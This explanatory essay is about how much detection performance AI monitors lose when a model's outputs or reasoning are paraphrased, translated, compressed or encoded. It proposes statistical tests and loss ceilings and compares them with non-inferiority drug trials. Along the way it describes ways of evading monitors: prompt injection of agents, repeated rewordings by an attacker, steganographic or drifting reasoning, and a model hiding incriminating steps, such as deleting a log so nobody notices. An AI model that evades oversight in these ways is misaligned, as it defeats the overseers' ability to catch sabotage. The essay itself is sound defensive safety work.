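# How much performance an AI monitor may lose when text or reasoning is paraphrased, obfuscated or encoded

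## What AI monitors read, and how rewriting can defeat them

An AI monitor reads what an AI model produces, or what goes on inside it, and flags behaviour of concern, such as an attempt to deceive a user or break into a computer. Companies run monitors because their staff cannot read everything that a widely used model writes. Some monitors are small classifiers and others are full language models, but all of them rely on examples or instructions worded in particular ways. The same content can also appear in other words, another language, shorthand or code, and a monitor that does well on the wording its builders tested may do much worse on these. Builders could decide in advance how large a drop in performance would mean they can no longer claim that the monitor works, but researchers have so far largely not set that limit.

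### Outputs, reasoning and activations

Suppose an AI assistant that pays a household's bills visits a web page where someone has planted an instruction to send money to a stranger, and the assistant obeys. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe a similar attack on a commercial AI agent, in which hidden text on a web page sent the agent to a user's banking site to extract the login details.

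A monitor of outputs and actions looks at the payment itself and flags the unfamiliar recipient. A monitor of the chain of thought (CoT) reads the text that the model writes before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what such a monitor might find: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor of activations reads the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes its input, rather than any text. The simplest monitor of this kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations and raises a flag when the sum passes a threshold. A probe trained on hijacked assistants might raise a flag while the assistant is still reading the page.

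Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, it can also be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Korbak and colleagues explain why the reasoning text should be informative. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models when they wrote, passes information through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a piece of text. If a task needs a longer chain of dependent steps than fits into one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Some of the work on hard tasks must therefore go through the text. On easy tasks, the model may think aloud only out of habit, which can change.

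Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, a monitor may miss the steps that matter. Korbak and colleagues concede that the model might write down harmless-looking steps and keep the incriminating ones in its activations. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures of this general sort in experiments where the model did need its reasoning text, but the experiments covered only benign behaviours as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

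Developers can combine these kinds of monitor. OpenAI described such a system on 29 October 2026, which NDTV Profit covered in *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Activation probes, which take little compute, screen the traffic and are set to accept some false alarms in order to catch more. An AI reviewer then examines the conversations, reasoning and tool use behind whatever the probes flagged, plus a random 5% of what they let through. Some internal traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. If a change of wording gets a bad case past the probes, the reviewer has only a 5% chance of seeing it.

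### Recall and false positives

Two numbers describe how well a monitor performs. Recall is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Most monitors score each case and flag those that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold raises both numbers. The table shows an invented monitor at two thresholds, on 100 bad cases and 10,000 harmless ones.

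| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Bad cases missed | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 500 | 100 |
| Harmless cases passed | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1% |

The monitor's recall is 90% in one column and 70% in the other, though only the threshold differs. A recall figure on its own is therefore close to meaningless. Evaluators usually report recall at a fixed false positive rate, here "70% recall at a 1% false positive rate", and use the same rate in every comparison.

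The right false positive rate depends on how much work an alarm creates. Even at the high threshold, 100 of the 170 alarms in the table are false, because harmless cases are much more common. Someone has to check them, and Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. But Korbak and colleagues note that a high false positive rate can be tolerable if an alarm only makes the system ask the model for a fresh answer.

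A single summary score can hide an increase in the bad cases a monitor misses. In an experiment in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), two CoT monitors and a linear probe each predicted, from partway through a small model's reasoning, whether its final response would be safe. Extra training meant to make the reasoning easier to monitor improved all three monitors' predictions on three sets of harmful requests. The paper's measures include balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases passed. That is reasonable for the experiment, but it would be a poor way to limit how much performance a monitor may lose. If a monitor went from 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate to 86% recall and a 1% false positive rate, its balanced accuracy would not change, but it would miss four more of every hundred bad cases.

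Recall is also hard to measure in live use, because computing it requires knowing how many bad cases the monitor missed. The builders of a test set know this because they put the bad cases there, but in live use they generally don't. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the shortage of reliably labelled data as a barrier to checking how a deployed system performs. OpenAI's random 5% sample partly addresses this problem. Three bad cases in the sample would suggest about sixty in everything the probes let through, provided that the reviewer recognises bad cases.

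### Four ways to change the form and keep the meaning

Here, a transformation is a change to the form of the monitored material that is meant to keep its meaning. Suppose a model's reasoning includes "I'll delete the log so that nobody notices." Paraphrasing might turn it into "With the record gone, this won't come to light." Translation puts it into another language. Compression shortens it, perhaps to "del log, stay unseen". Encoding replaces the ordinary words with signs whose meaning depends on a convention, so a reader who doesn't know the convention sees either nonsense or something innocent.

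Paraphrase, translation, compression and encoding place different demands on a monitor. Paraphrase mainly tests whether the monitor relies on particular words or on their meaning. Translation also tests whether it can read the language, and a monitor may fail in Swahili for reasons unrelated to deception. Compression removes redundancy that helps any reader, human or machine, and heavy compression removes content too. A monitor that lacks the convention used to encode a text may be unable to extract any information from it, however well it reads plain text. Tolerating a performance loss of five percentage points might be sensible for paraphrase but unrealistic for encoding, so a single limit for all four would be either too lax or impossible to meet.

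Rewriting can also defeat a probe, even though a probe uses the model's activations and not the text. Different words produce different activations, so the weighted sum that picked out deception in English prose may miss it in terse notes. A model that understands both versions might represent their shared meaning similarly enough for the probe to keep working, but this has to be measured for each probe.

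A paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning of the original, but it sometimes fails to. If it turns a plan to delete a log into a remark about tidying files, a monitor that passes it has made no mistake, and a tester who counts a miss overstates the loss. Testers also need to paraphrase the harmless cases, to check whether unfamiliar phrasing of any kind triggers the monitor. If a monitor still flags 70 of 100 bad cases after paraphrase but also flags 600 of 10,000 harmless ones for this reason, its detection rate alone makes it seem more robust than it is.

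### Users, adversaries and drift

The same paraphrase can come about in different ways, and how it came about decides which statistic matters.

Ordinary users make typing errors, write in a second language, or use the slang of their trade without trying to evade the monitor. For this kind of variation, the monitor's average performance on a representative sample is the right measure.

Average performance is a poor guide when an adversary can pick the wording that works. Korbak and colleagues say that most of the risk might lie in cases where a human attacker or a misaligned model is trying to evade the monitor, and they suggest that evaluations may need a red team, a group that tries to defeat a safeguard. Suppose that each rewording of a bad request has an independent 5% chance of getting past the monitor. Over ordinary users, this lowers recall by five percentage points, but an attacker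 who can try twenty versions gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Whether the attacker really has twenty tries and learns which ones succeeded is part of the threat model, which describes who might try to defeat the monitor, what they can see and change, and what they want.

Finally, a model's reasoning can drift away from readable language without an adversary. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, and that reward does not depend on whether the reasoning stays readable. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained this way moved away from legible English. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, adds that long reasoning costs money, which gives developers a motive to penalise length, and that a model under such a penalty may use increasingly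 dense shorthand. Drift is discouraged because training usually also penalises straying too far from the model's earlier behaviour, and because the final answer has to be intelligible to earn its reward. But Schulz warns that the penalty for changed behaviour might favour hidden meanings over visible ones, since ordinary-looking text with a shifted meaning would not incur it.

If such changes go far enough, they produce encoded reasoning, which is text that helps the model reason but whose useful content a monitor cannot read. Schulz divides it into three forms. In linguistic drift, the model develops its own vocabulary or language, which looks opaque to an outside reader. In steganography, the model hides additional meaning in text that reads like normal reasoning. In alien reasoning, the model uses concepts so far from human ones that they have no straightforward translation.

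Schulz wrote in October 2025 that nobody had shown current models encoding their reasoning to a significant degree unless someone instructed or trained them to. The studies he reviews found that models could evade monitors with enough instruction or training. He also mentions that OpenAI's o3 model used some words in non-standard ways. Korbak makes a similar observation in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, and adds that it is unclear how far this usage hampers monitoring. Opinion about alien reasoning is more divided. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, drew on interviews with 25 experts, and the accompanying post lists the extent and impact of non-human concepts among the points on which they disagreed.

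The effect of encoded reasoning on a monitor is harder to measure than the effect of paraphrase. A tester who rewords a transcript has both versions and can compare the monitor's results on them. When a model drifts into its own dialect, there is no plain-English original to compare against, and with steganography the tester may not even know that a message is hidden. A small measured loss on paraphrased transcripts is therefore decent evidence that the monitor can handle variation in users' wording, but weak evidence that it can handle the model's own.

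### What "this monitor catches deception" leaves out

Suppose a company announces that its monitor catches deception, and a critic shows that it misses most deceptive transcripts written in telegraphic English. The company can reply that it never meant to include telegraphic English. If the critic then shows that ordinary paraphrases lower recall by ten points, the company can say that ten points is not much. Both replies might be fair, because the company never specified which styles of writing its claim covered or how large a drop in recall would refute it, which leaves the claim compatible with almost any result.

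A claim that could turn out false would run more like this: at a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor has 70% recall on deceptive English transcripts, and paraphrase by a named method lowers that by no more than five points. The five points are the loss ceiling, the largest fall that the claim may survive. A rejection rule goes with it and says which test result obliges the company to withdraw or narrow the claim. Both have to be in place before the test, since anyone who has already seen a seven-point loss will find reasons why eight is acceptable. (The arithmetic of choosing a ceiling, and of deciding how many cases a test needs, is a separate matter.)

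The field has not agreed on such numbers. Korbak and his 40 co-authors, many of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wrote that it was "unclear what level of monitorability is sufficient for ensuring safety in a given domain". Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect relevant facts about a model's behaviour from the evidence it gets. They added that knowing a monitor's accuracy is not enough to determine whether it will prevent harm. They recommended that developers converge on standard evaluations and publish the results in the documents released with a model.

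Rao and colleagues found something similar, though they define monitoring more broadly, as any measurement of an AI system after release, including server logs and user surveys. Only some of their findings therefore concern monitors in the sense used here. They held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They report the lack of agreed metrics only by quoting others. Morales and colleagues wrote that the choice of metrics "is not standardized in the AI community", and a participant complained of having no standards to monitor against. Rao and colleagues also list setting performance baselines and thresholds as a gap, and participants asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. A ceiling on a monitor's performance loss is a threshold of this kind, applied to the monitor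 itself.

Rao and colleagues report that monitoring depends heavily on the use case, and a loss in monitor performance that is harmless in a homework helper could be disastrous in an agent with access to a power grid. That is a good argument against setting one ceiling on the loss for everybody, but it doesn't excuse a developer who knows the use case and still names no ceiling. A published target may also lead people to satisfy the measure and neglect what it is meant to track. Under the scoring method in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, for example, a model could earn a perfect monitorability score just by declaring every attribute of a case influential.

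A numerical ceiling on how much performance a monitor may lose may have been published since 2025, but none seems to be in general use. Much of the later work is about how to measure monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls efficient measurement "an open problem" and proposes two proxies that are easier to measure. These are legibility, or whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, or whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommended that the field develop standards for measuring monitorability, which suggests that the Forum did not think adequate ones existed. A developer may have set a limit in its internal rules, but without a shared figure, anyone who makes a claim about a monitor has to choose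 a ceiling and justify it.

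## How to set a ceiling on lost recall and test against it

A ceiling on lost recall is easiest to defend when it is based on how many missed cases the monitor's operator could accept. A round number, or a figure slightly above what other monitors lose, is unrelated to the damage a missed case does.

### From tolerable misses to a ceiling

In this invented example, a company lets AI agents write its software and runs a monitor over their reasoning. It expects about 50 serious sabotage attempts over a model's working life and judges that it could recover from 10 that nobody notices. The monitor must therefore catch at least 40 of the 50, which is a recall of 0.80. Its recall on plain text is 0.92, so the ceiling on recall lost when an agent paraphrases its reasoning is 12 percentage points.

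The same sum works for other figures. If the company expects N attempts, can tolerate m misses and has measured a recall of r on plain text, then:

loss ceiling = r − (1 − m/N)

The result depends heavily on N, which the company can only guess at. With 100 attempts and the same 10 tolerable misses, the monitor would need a recall of 0.90, and the ceiling would shrink to 2 points. With 125 attempts, the monitor would miss 10 even if they were all in plain text, so the company could not tolerate any loss of recall. The company should probably use a figure for N near the top of its plausible range.

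"At most 10" is also ambiguous, since it could mean at most 10 on average or at most 10 with high confidence. A monitor with a recall of exactly 0.80 misses 10 of 50 attempts on average, but has about a 42% chance of missing more than 10. To be 95% sure of staying within 10, the company would need a recall of about 0.87, which leaves a ceiling of only 5 points. Suppose it accepts the average instead, which gives a ceiling of 12 points.

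### Why the ceiling needs a floor beside it

A monitor whose recall falls from 0.50 to 0.38 also loses 12 points. It stays within the ceiling, yet it would miss 31 of the 50 attempts. A monitor with a recall of 0.10 on plain text passes automatically, because it cannot lose more than 10 points. The company therefore also needs a floor of 0.80 for recall on paraphrased text, whatever the recall was on plain text.

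The company needs a ceiling as well as a floor because the floor only secures acceptable recall on the tested paraphrase, and the monitor will also encounter other rewordings. Suppose an upgraded monitor has a recall of 0.99 on plain text and 0.81 after paraphrase. It clears the floor of 0.80, but the 18-point loss suggests that it relies heavily on particular phrases, and a slightly different rewording could easily take its recall below the floor. A ceiling gives the company a reason to reject this monitor before that happens.

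Which of two losses looks worse can depend on the scale. Falls in recall from 0.92 to 0.80 and from 0.50 to 0.38 are both 12 percentage points. The first preserves more of the original recall (87%, compared with 76%) but multiplies the misses by more (2.5, compared with about 1.2). Percentage points suit this company because its limit is a number of attempts, and with 50 attempts, each point lost adds half a missed attempt on average.

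### The paired test

To test the claim, the company gathers 300 transcripts it knows are bad, paraphrases each one, and runs the monitor on both versions. The monitor flags 276 of the originals and 256 of the paraphrases.

| | Flagged after paraphrase | Missed after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged on plain text | 251 | 25 |
| Missed on plain text | 5 | 19 |

After paraphrasing, the monitor missed 25 cases it had caught before and caught 5 it had missed. Some changes in both directions are expected, since many cases score close to the threshold and a probe's scores can also contain a little numerical noise. The net loss is 20 of 300 cases, or 6.7 percentage points of recall.

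That figure is an estimate from a sample, so the company also needs to know how far off it might be. Count each lost case as +1, each gained case as −1 and each unchanged case as 0. The average of these scores is the net loss, and the usual formula for the standard error of an average gives the uncertainty. With b cases lost, c gained and n in total:

net loss = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

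Here the standard error is √(30 − 400/300) / 300, or about 1.8 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the net loss plus 1.645 standard errors, or about 9.6 points. The claim passes because this bound is below 12 points. If the true loss were 12 points or more, a bound below 12 would occur in at most about one test in twenty.

With only 60 cases, of which the monitor loses 5 and gains 1, the net loss is again 6.7 points. But the standard error is now about 4.0 points and the upper bound about 13.2, so the company has not established its claim. The result doesn't refute the claim either, since that would require a lower bound above the ceiling, as in the last row below.

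| Bad cases | Lost | Gained | Net loss (points) | Lower bound | Upper bound | Claim of at most 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 5 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 9.6 | Established |
| 60 | 5 | 1 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 13.2 | Not established |
| 300 | 60 | 5 | 18.3 | 14.3 | 22.4 | Refuted |

A small test can mislead in the company's favour if the company reports only whether the loss is statistically significant. On the 60 cases, a standard test of the hypothesis that paraphrase makes no difference would find no significant loss at the 5% level. The company could truthfully announce this, even though the same data are consistent with a loss of 13 points. Requiring the upper bound on the loss to lie under the ceiling removes the incentive to test too few cases, because a smaller sample usually raises the upper bound and makes the requirement harder to meet.

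If the monitor's true loss is 6.7 points and the same proportion of cases change, a test with 60 cases has about a 38% chance of establishing the claim. The chance rises to 80% with about 210 cases and to roughly 90% with 300. These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough when only six cases change, so a small test needs an exact method.

Pairing makes the test more efficient. If the company had measured plain recall on one set of 300 transcripts and paraphrased recall on another, with the same results, differences between the sets would have added noise and raised the upper bound to about 10.9.

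The formula assumes that the 300 cases are independent, but cases in a test set often aren't. Suppose the company wrote 30 sabotage scenarios and generated ten transcripts from each. If the monitor fails on one transcript in a scenario, it's more likely to fail on the others. If results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.3, the upper bound would rise from 9.6 to about 12.3, and the test would no longer establish the claim. For the same reason, five paraphrases of each of 300 transcripts don't count as 1,500 independent cases.

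The recall floor of 0.80 needs its own test. After paraphrase, the monitor catches 256 of 300 cases, a recall of 0.853. The one-sided 95% lower bound is about 0.82, so the monitor meets the floor. In the 60-case version, recall is 0.85 but the lower bound is about 0.77, so that test doesn't show that the monitor meets the floor either.

### Non-inferiority margins in drug trials

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When an effective treatment for a serious illness exists, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one and try to show that it is not much worse. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes how to do this. Researchers fix a margin M in advance and start from the assumption that the new drug is worse by M or more.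 They reject that assumption only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the shortfall lies below M. In the paired test, the monitor on plain text corresponds to the existing drug, and the monitor on paraphrased text corresponds to the new one.

The guidance distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect of the existing drug compared with a placebo. Ruling out a shortfall of M1 shows only that the new drug has some effect. M2 is the largest shortfall that doctors would accept, and it cannot exceed M1. For reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, the existing drug was streptokinase. Earlier trials showed that streptokinase lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1, and that bound became M1. The decision-makers judged that a new drug had to preserve at least half the benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The INJECT trial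 ruled out an increase in mortality that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

The company's 12 points correspond to M2 because both depend on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) requires researchers to justify the margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and states that no rule covers every clinical situation.

The problem of the weak monitor also arises in drug trials. If the existing drug doesn't work in a particular trial, the new drug can match it and still be useless. The FDA uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to detect a real difference between treatments. Researchers can't demonstrate this directly without a placebo group, so they have to argue from earlier trials that the existing drug would have worked. The company doesn't have to rely on earlier results, because it can measure the monitor's recall on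 plain text in the same test.

But the company must show that its paraphrases were demanding enough. The FDA warns that careless work is especially dangerous in non-inferiority trials. Poor measurement in these trials can hide a drug's shortfall and let a bad drug pass, whereas in a trial meant to show that a drug is better, it tends to hide the benefit and make the trial fail. Similarly, a paraphrasing tool that changes only a few words per transcript could let a weak monitor pass the company's test. The company can check for this by running a crude keyword filter on the same 300 pairs. If even the filter loses almost no recall, the paraphrases were too mild to test the monitor.

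The FDA's usual standard is also stricter than the example's. It uses a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a drug whose shortfall equals the margin, compared with the 5% the company allowed. Under the FDA's standard, the upper bound in the 300-case test would be about 10.2 points, and the claim would still pass.

The analogy has limits. The FDA guidance covers effectiveness and explicitly excludes using such trials to evaluate a drug's safety, whereas a monitor's recall matters because of safety. A draft EMA guideline is broader and includes comparisons of risk profiles. A more serious difference is that a monitored model or its user may look for wording that evades the monitor, whereas patients do not try to make a drug fail. The FDA also allows some flexibility when the upper bound slightly exceeds M2 but stays well below M1, and leaves the decision to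 clinical judgement. That may be sensible for an agency that reviews companies' drugs, but a company that judges its own monitor has an interest in being flexible, so its rejection rule should not allow this flexibility.

### Choices to make before the test

The company could pass almost any test of recall by lowering the monitor's threshold afterwards. Suppose this recovered 20 of the 25 lost cases but raised the false positive rate from 1% to 4%. The measured net loss would be zero, but only because the company had accepted more false alarms. It should therefore set the threshold on plain text and use it unchanged on the paraphrases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper on activation monitors for AI agents, acknowledges that freezing a monitor's settings is not a new idea. It adds an audit of whether thresholds calibrated for low false positive rates carry over to new data.

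To be 95% sure that a threshold's true false positive rate is at most 1%, the company needs at least 299 harmless examples, even if it sets the threshold above the highest score among them. With fewer, there is more than a 5% chance that every example came from the lowest-scoring 99% of harmless text, which would make the threshold too low.

The company also needs a limit on false positives after paraphrase, since a monitor that flags any odd phrasing will do well on recall. It might set the limit at 2%. If the monitor then raises 12 false alarms on 1,000 paraphrased harmless transcripts, the upper bound on its false positive rate is about 1.9%, and it passes.

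Someone has to check that the paraphrases still contain the incriminating content, and a selective check can bias the result. If the tester rereads only the 25 lost cases and discards 10 because their paraphrases seem harmless, the net loss drops from 6.7 points to 3.4. But some of the 251 paraphrases that the monitor still flagged, which the tester didn't check, may have lost their incriminating content too. The reviewers should read all 300 paraphrases without knowing whether the monitor flagged them, and the company should decide beforehand what counts as incriminating. It should also report how many pairs it discarded. If the reviewers reject a third of the paraphrases, the remaining ones may be the mildest, and the company needs to improve the paraphrasing method before the test can support any claim.

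Most companies will want to test more than one transformation. Suppose a company tests twenty, and the monitor's true loss is exactly 12 points on each. At the 5% level, about one should pass by luck, and the chance that at least one does is about 64% if the tests are independent. Any passes the company then advertised would be due to luck. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by twenty and test each transformation at 0.25%. This raises the multiplier in the upper bound from 1.645 to about 2.81, which would put the bound in the 300-case test at 11.7 points, only just under the ceiling.

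No such correction is necessary if the company claims that the monitor stays within the ceiling on every one of the twenty transformations. The claim then fails if any one test fails, and a false claim has at most a 5% chance of passing, because the transformation that makes it false has to pass too. A good monitor may fail one of the twenty tests by bad luck, so the company needs larger samples. Corrections also matter when a tester tries many thresholds. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a method called Learn-Then-Test, which treats the choice of a threshold as a multiple-testing problem. It assumes that each candidate's risk is too high unless the data show otherwise.

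### Average and worst-case ceilings

A test can follow all of these rules and still hide a complete failure on paraphrased cases if it mixes them with plain ones. Suppose a tenth of bad cases are paraphrased and the monitor misses all of them, while its recall on plain cases is 0.92. Its overall recall is 0.9 × 0.92, or about 0.83, which is above the floor of 0.80, and the overall loss of about 9 points is under the ceiling.

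The average is accurate if exactly a tenth of the 50 attempts are paraphrased. The company then misses those 5 and about 3.6 of the others, which is within its budget of 10. But the company does not control this share, because users can choose their wording and a model's reasoning can drift. If the share rises above about 13%, overall recall drops below 0.80, and if all attempts are paraphrased, the monitor catches none.

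The company has to decide whether its ceiling applies to the average or to the worst case. An average ceiling suits variation that nobody chooses, such as the mix of dialects among users, provided that the company keeps checking the mix. Under a worst-case ceiling, the monitor has to stay within the limit on every transformation.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives some evidence on what pooling can hide, although it concerns changes of tools rather than of wording. It studies controls on the calls that language-model agents make to outside tools. The experimenters set thresholds on three groups of tools and tested them on a fourth group in a different environment. A threshold calibrated on the pooled data kept violations within the limit in 12 of 24 conditions. Fixed thresholds set separately for each role did so in 19 conditions but failed in the other five.

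"Worst case" can also mean the worst outcome for each bad case. Suppose the company tests four paraphrase methods and each lowers the monitor's recall by 6 points, well within the 12-point ceiling. An attacker who can try all four gets an extra 24% of bad cases past the monitor if each method defeats it on different cases, but if they all defeat it on the same cases, the extra is only 6%, the same as with one method. The company can tell which is true by counting a case as lost if any of its four versions escapes.

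That count grows with the number of versions, and with unlimited rewording, some version of nearly every case will probably evade the monitor. A worst-case ceiling therefore makes sense only for a named set of transformations and a stated number of tries. The number of tries to allow depends on which attackers the claim covers.

The highest of several measured losses also tends to overstate the true worst loss. If ten transformations each have a true loss of 6.7 points and the company tests each on a separate set of 60 cases, the highest measured loss would be about 13 points on average. The company might then abandon a monitor that is well within its ceiling. This is another reason a worst-case claim needs larger samples.

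### Why a calibrated threshold does not replace the test

A monitor still needs a test on paraphrased text even if the method used to set its threshold comes with a mathematical guarantee about its error rate. Conformal risk control, for example, uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the expected error rate below a limit.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a monitor that watches a language model's output as it appears. A second model, the verifier, gives the output a safety score at each step. The monitor, called CRC, raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. Low scores are suspicious here, so a higher threshold catches more bad cases but also causes more false alarms. Most of the paper's experiments limit false alarms, but it also describes a version that limits missed detections, which is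 the version relevant to recall.

For that version, the operator takes n bad cases with known labels and counts how many the monitor would miss at each possible threshold. The operator then picks the lowest threshold for which:

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 acts as a safety margin, as if one more case had come in and the monitor had missed it. Suppose the invented company uses its 300 plain-text cases and a limit of 8.5%. A threshold at which the monitor misses 24 cases is acceptable because 25/301 is 8.3%, but 25 misses would be too many because 26/301 is 8.6%. The company ends up with 24 misses, so its recall is again 0.92.

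The expected miss rate on new bad cases is guaranteed not to exceed 8.5% if each new case is exchangeable with the 300 calibration cases, meaning that all 301 were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's lowest score is then equally likely to take any of the 301 ranks, from most to least suspicious. The monitor misses the case only if that score stays above the threshold, and the equal chance of each rank limits how often this can happen.

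Paraphrase breaks the assumption that a new case has an equal chance of every rank. If the verifier scores paraphrased sabotage as less suspicious than plain sabotage, the new case will tend to land among those the monitor misses. In the company's test, the monitor missed 44 of 300 paraphrased cases, or 14.7%. The calculation would still give 8.3%, because it uses only the plain-text scores. Schirmer and colleagues state the assumption that calibration data come from the same distribution as deployment data. They also list as a limitation that the monitor inherits any weakness of the verifier against adversaries. Their experiments do not include a change of wording between calibration and use.

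The company could recalibrate on paraphrased cases, which would restore the guarantee for text like the new calibration set. It would need labelled bad cases in that form, and it would have to accept more false alarms because catching the extra cases takes a higher threshold. The guarantee would fail again if an attacker studied the new threshold and changed the wording. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* describes a similar limit. Its thresholds worked on an unfamiliar group of tools, but the paper treats this as an observed result and not as an extension of the guarantee.

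Even without any shift, the basic guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses more than the limit allows. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which keeps the error rate below the limit for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets. They recommend it when a single violation has serious consequences and there are enough calibration data. A sabotage monitor seems to meet the first condition.

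The value of a guarantee also depends on which error it covers. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the research, reports detection rates with false alarms limited to 20%. The monitor caught almost 99.5% of harmful outputs in one dataset and 32% of harmful conversations in another. The false-alarm guarantee held in both, so a company that quoted only the guarantee would leave out the detection rate, which is more important. Schirmer and colleagues write that they know of no other monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a limit on missed detections.

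### What should follow a breach

If the company's test gives the result in the last row of the earlier table, a loss of 18.3 points with a lower bound of 14.3, then recall on paraphrased text is down to 0.74 and the claim is false. The company can withdraw the claim, narrow it, or add another layer of protection and make a new claim about the combination.

Withdrawal means the company stops relying on the monitor wherever paraphrase might occur and pauses any work that depended on it. Narrowing the claim is less disruptive but easy to abuse. The company could claim only that the monitor works on plain English reasoning, which would be true but would do nothing about paraphrased sabotage. A narrower claim is useful only if the company also has a way to recognise material outside it and a plan for handling that material, such as sending it to human reviewers.

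The original budget determines how many attempts a second monitor must catch. If all 50 attempts were paraphrased, the first monitor would miss about 13, and the second would have to catch at least 3 or 4 of those. The company has to measure the second monitor on the cases the first one missed, because if both depend on the same phrases, the second could have an overall recall of 0.80 and still catch none of them. The company should also recount the false positives, since two monitors usually raise more alarms than one.

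OpenAI went through something like this sequence in July 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a new long-running model internally saw failures that existing evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. The response was sensible, but OpenAI worked it out after the failures, whereas a rejection rule would settle in advance which failures require a pause.

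OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that companies should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI models as about aviation or nuclear power.

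A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines more fully. According to 卜, they call for monitoring with high recall on known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and any senior leader who reviews it can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

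That last provision is close to a rejection rule, but it leaves open how large a problem has to be. A 5-point loss of recall under paraphrase might or might not invalidate a safety case, and the people who ran the training would have an incentive to argue that it doesn't. "High recall" is vague in the same way. Neither 卜 nor a shorter report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, gives a figure for the required recall, the acceptable loss or the time limit on alerts. The guidelines therefore probably contain none, since a required level of recall would have been among their most newsworthy details.

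OpenAI has published numbers for other parts of its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (August 2026) reported that the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false, and OpenAI expected them to pause the activity if they could not. The system added an estimated 20% to the inference compute that it monitored. Both time limits apply only after the monitor flags something, so they do not cover the violations it misses when recall falls.

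Later statements from OpenAI have the same gap. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reports introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review between stages of development. The test it describes for each stage is whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on AI capability, the first of which would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one shared benchmark. The article mentions no level of monitoring performance that would count as reliable.

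Anthropic had already sketched a more definite rule in 2024, in one of its hypothetical safety cases. That case relied on detectors for internal features linked to harmful plans. If these fired "more than a handful of times" in deployment, the imagined developer would discontinue the model and return to a weaker one. The consequence is specific and set in advance, although "a handful" would need a number. Anthropic stressed that the sketches were not commitments, and it deliberately set no overall threshold for risk. The developer would also need a separate rule for lost recall, because this one would never apply if a change in the model made the detectors miss its harmful plans.

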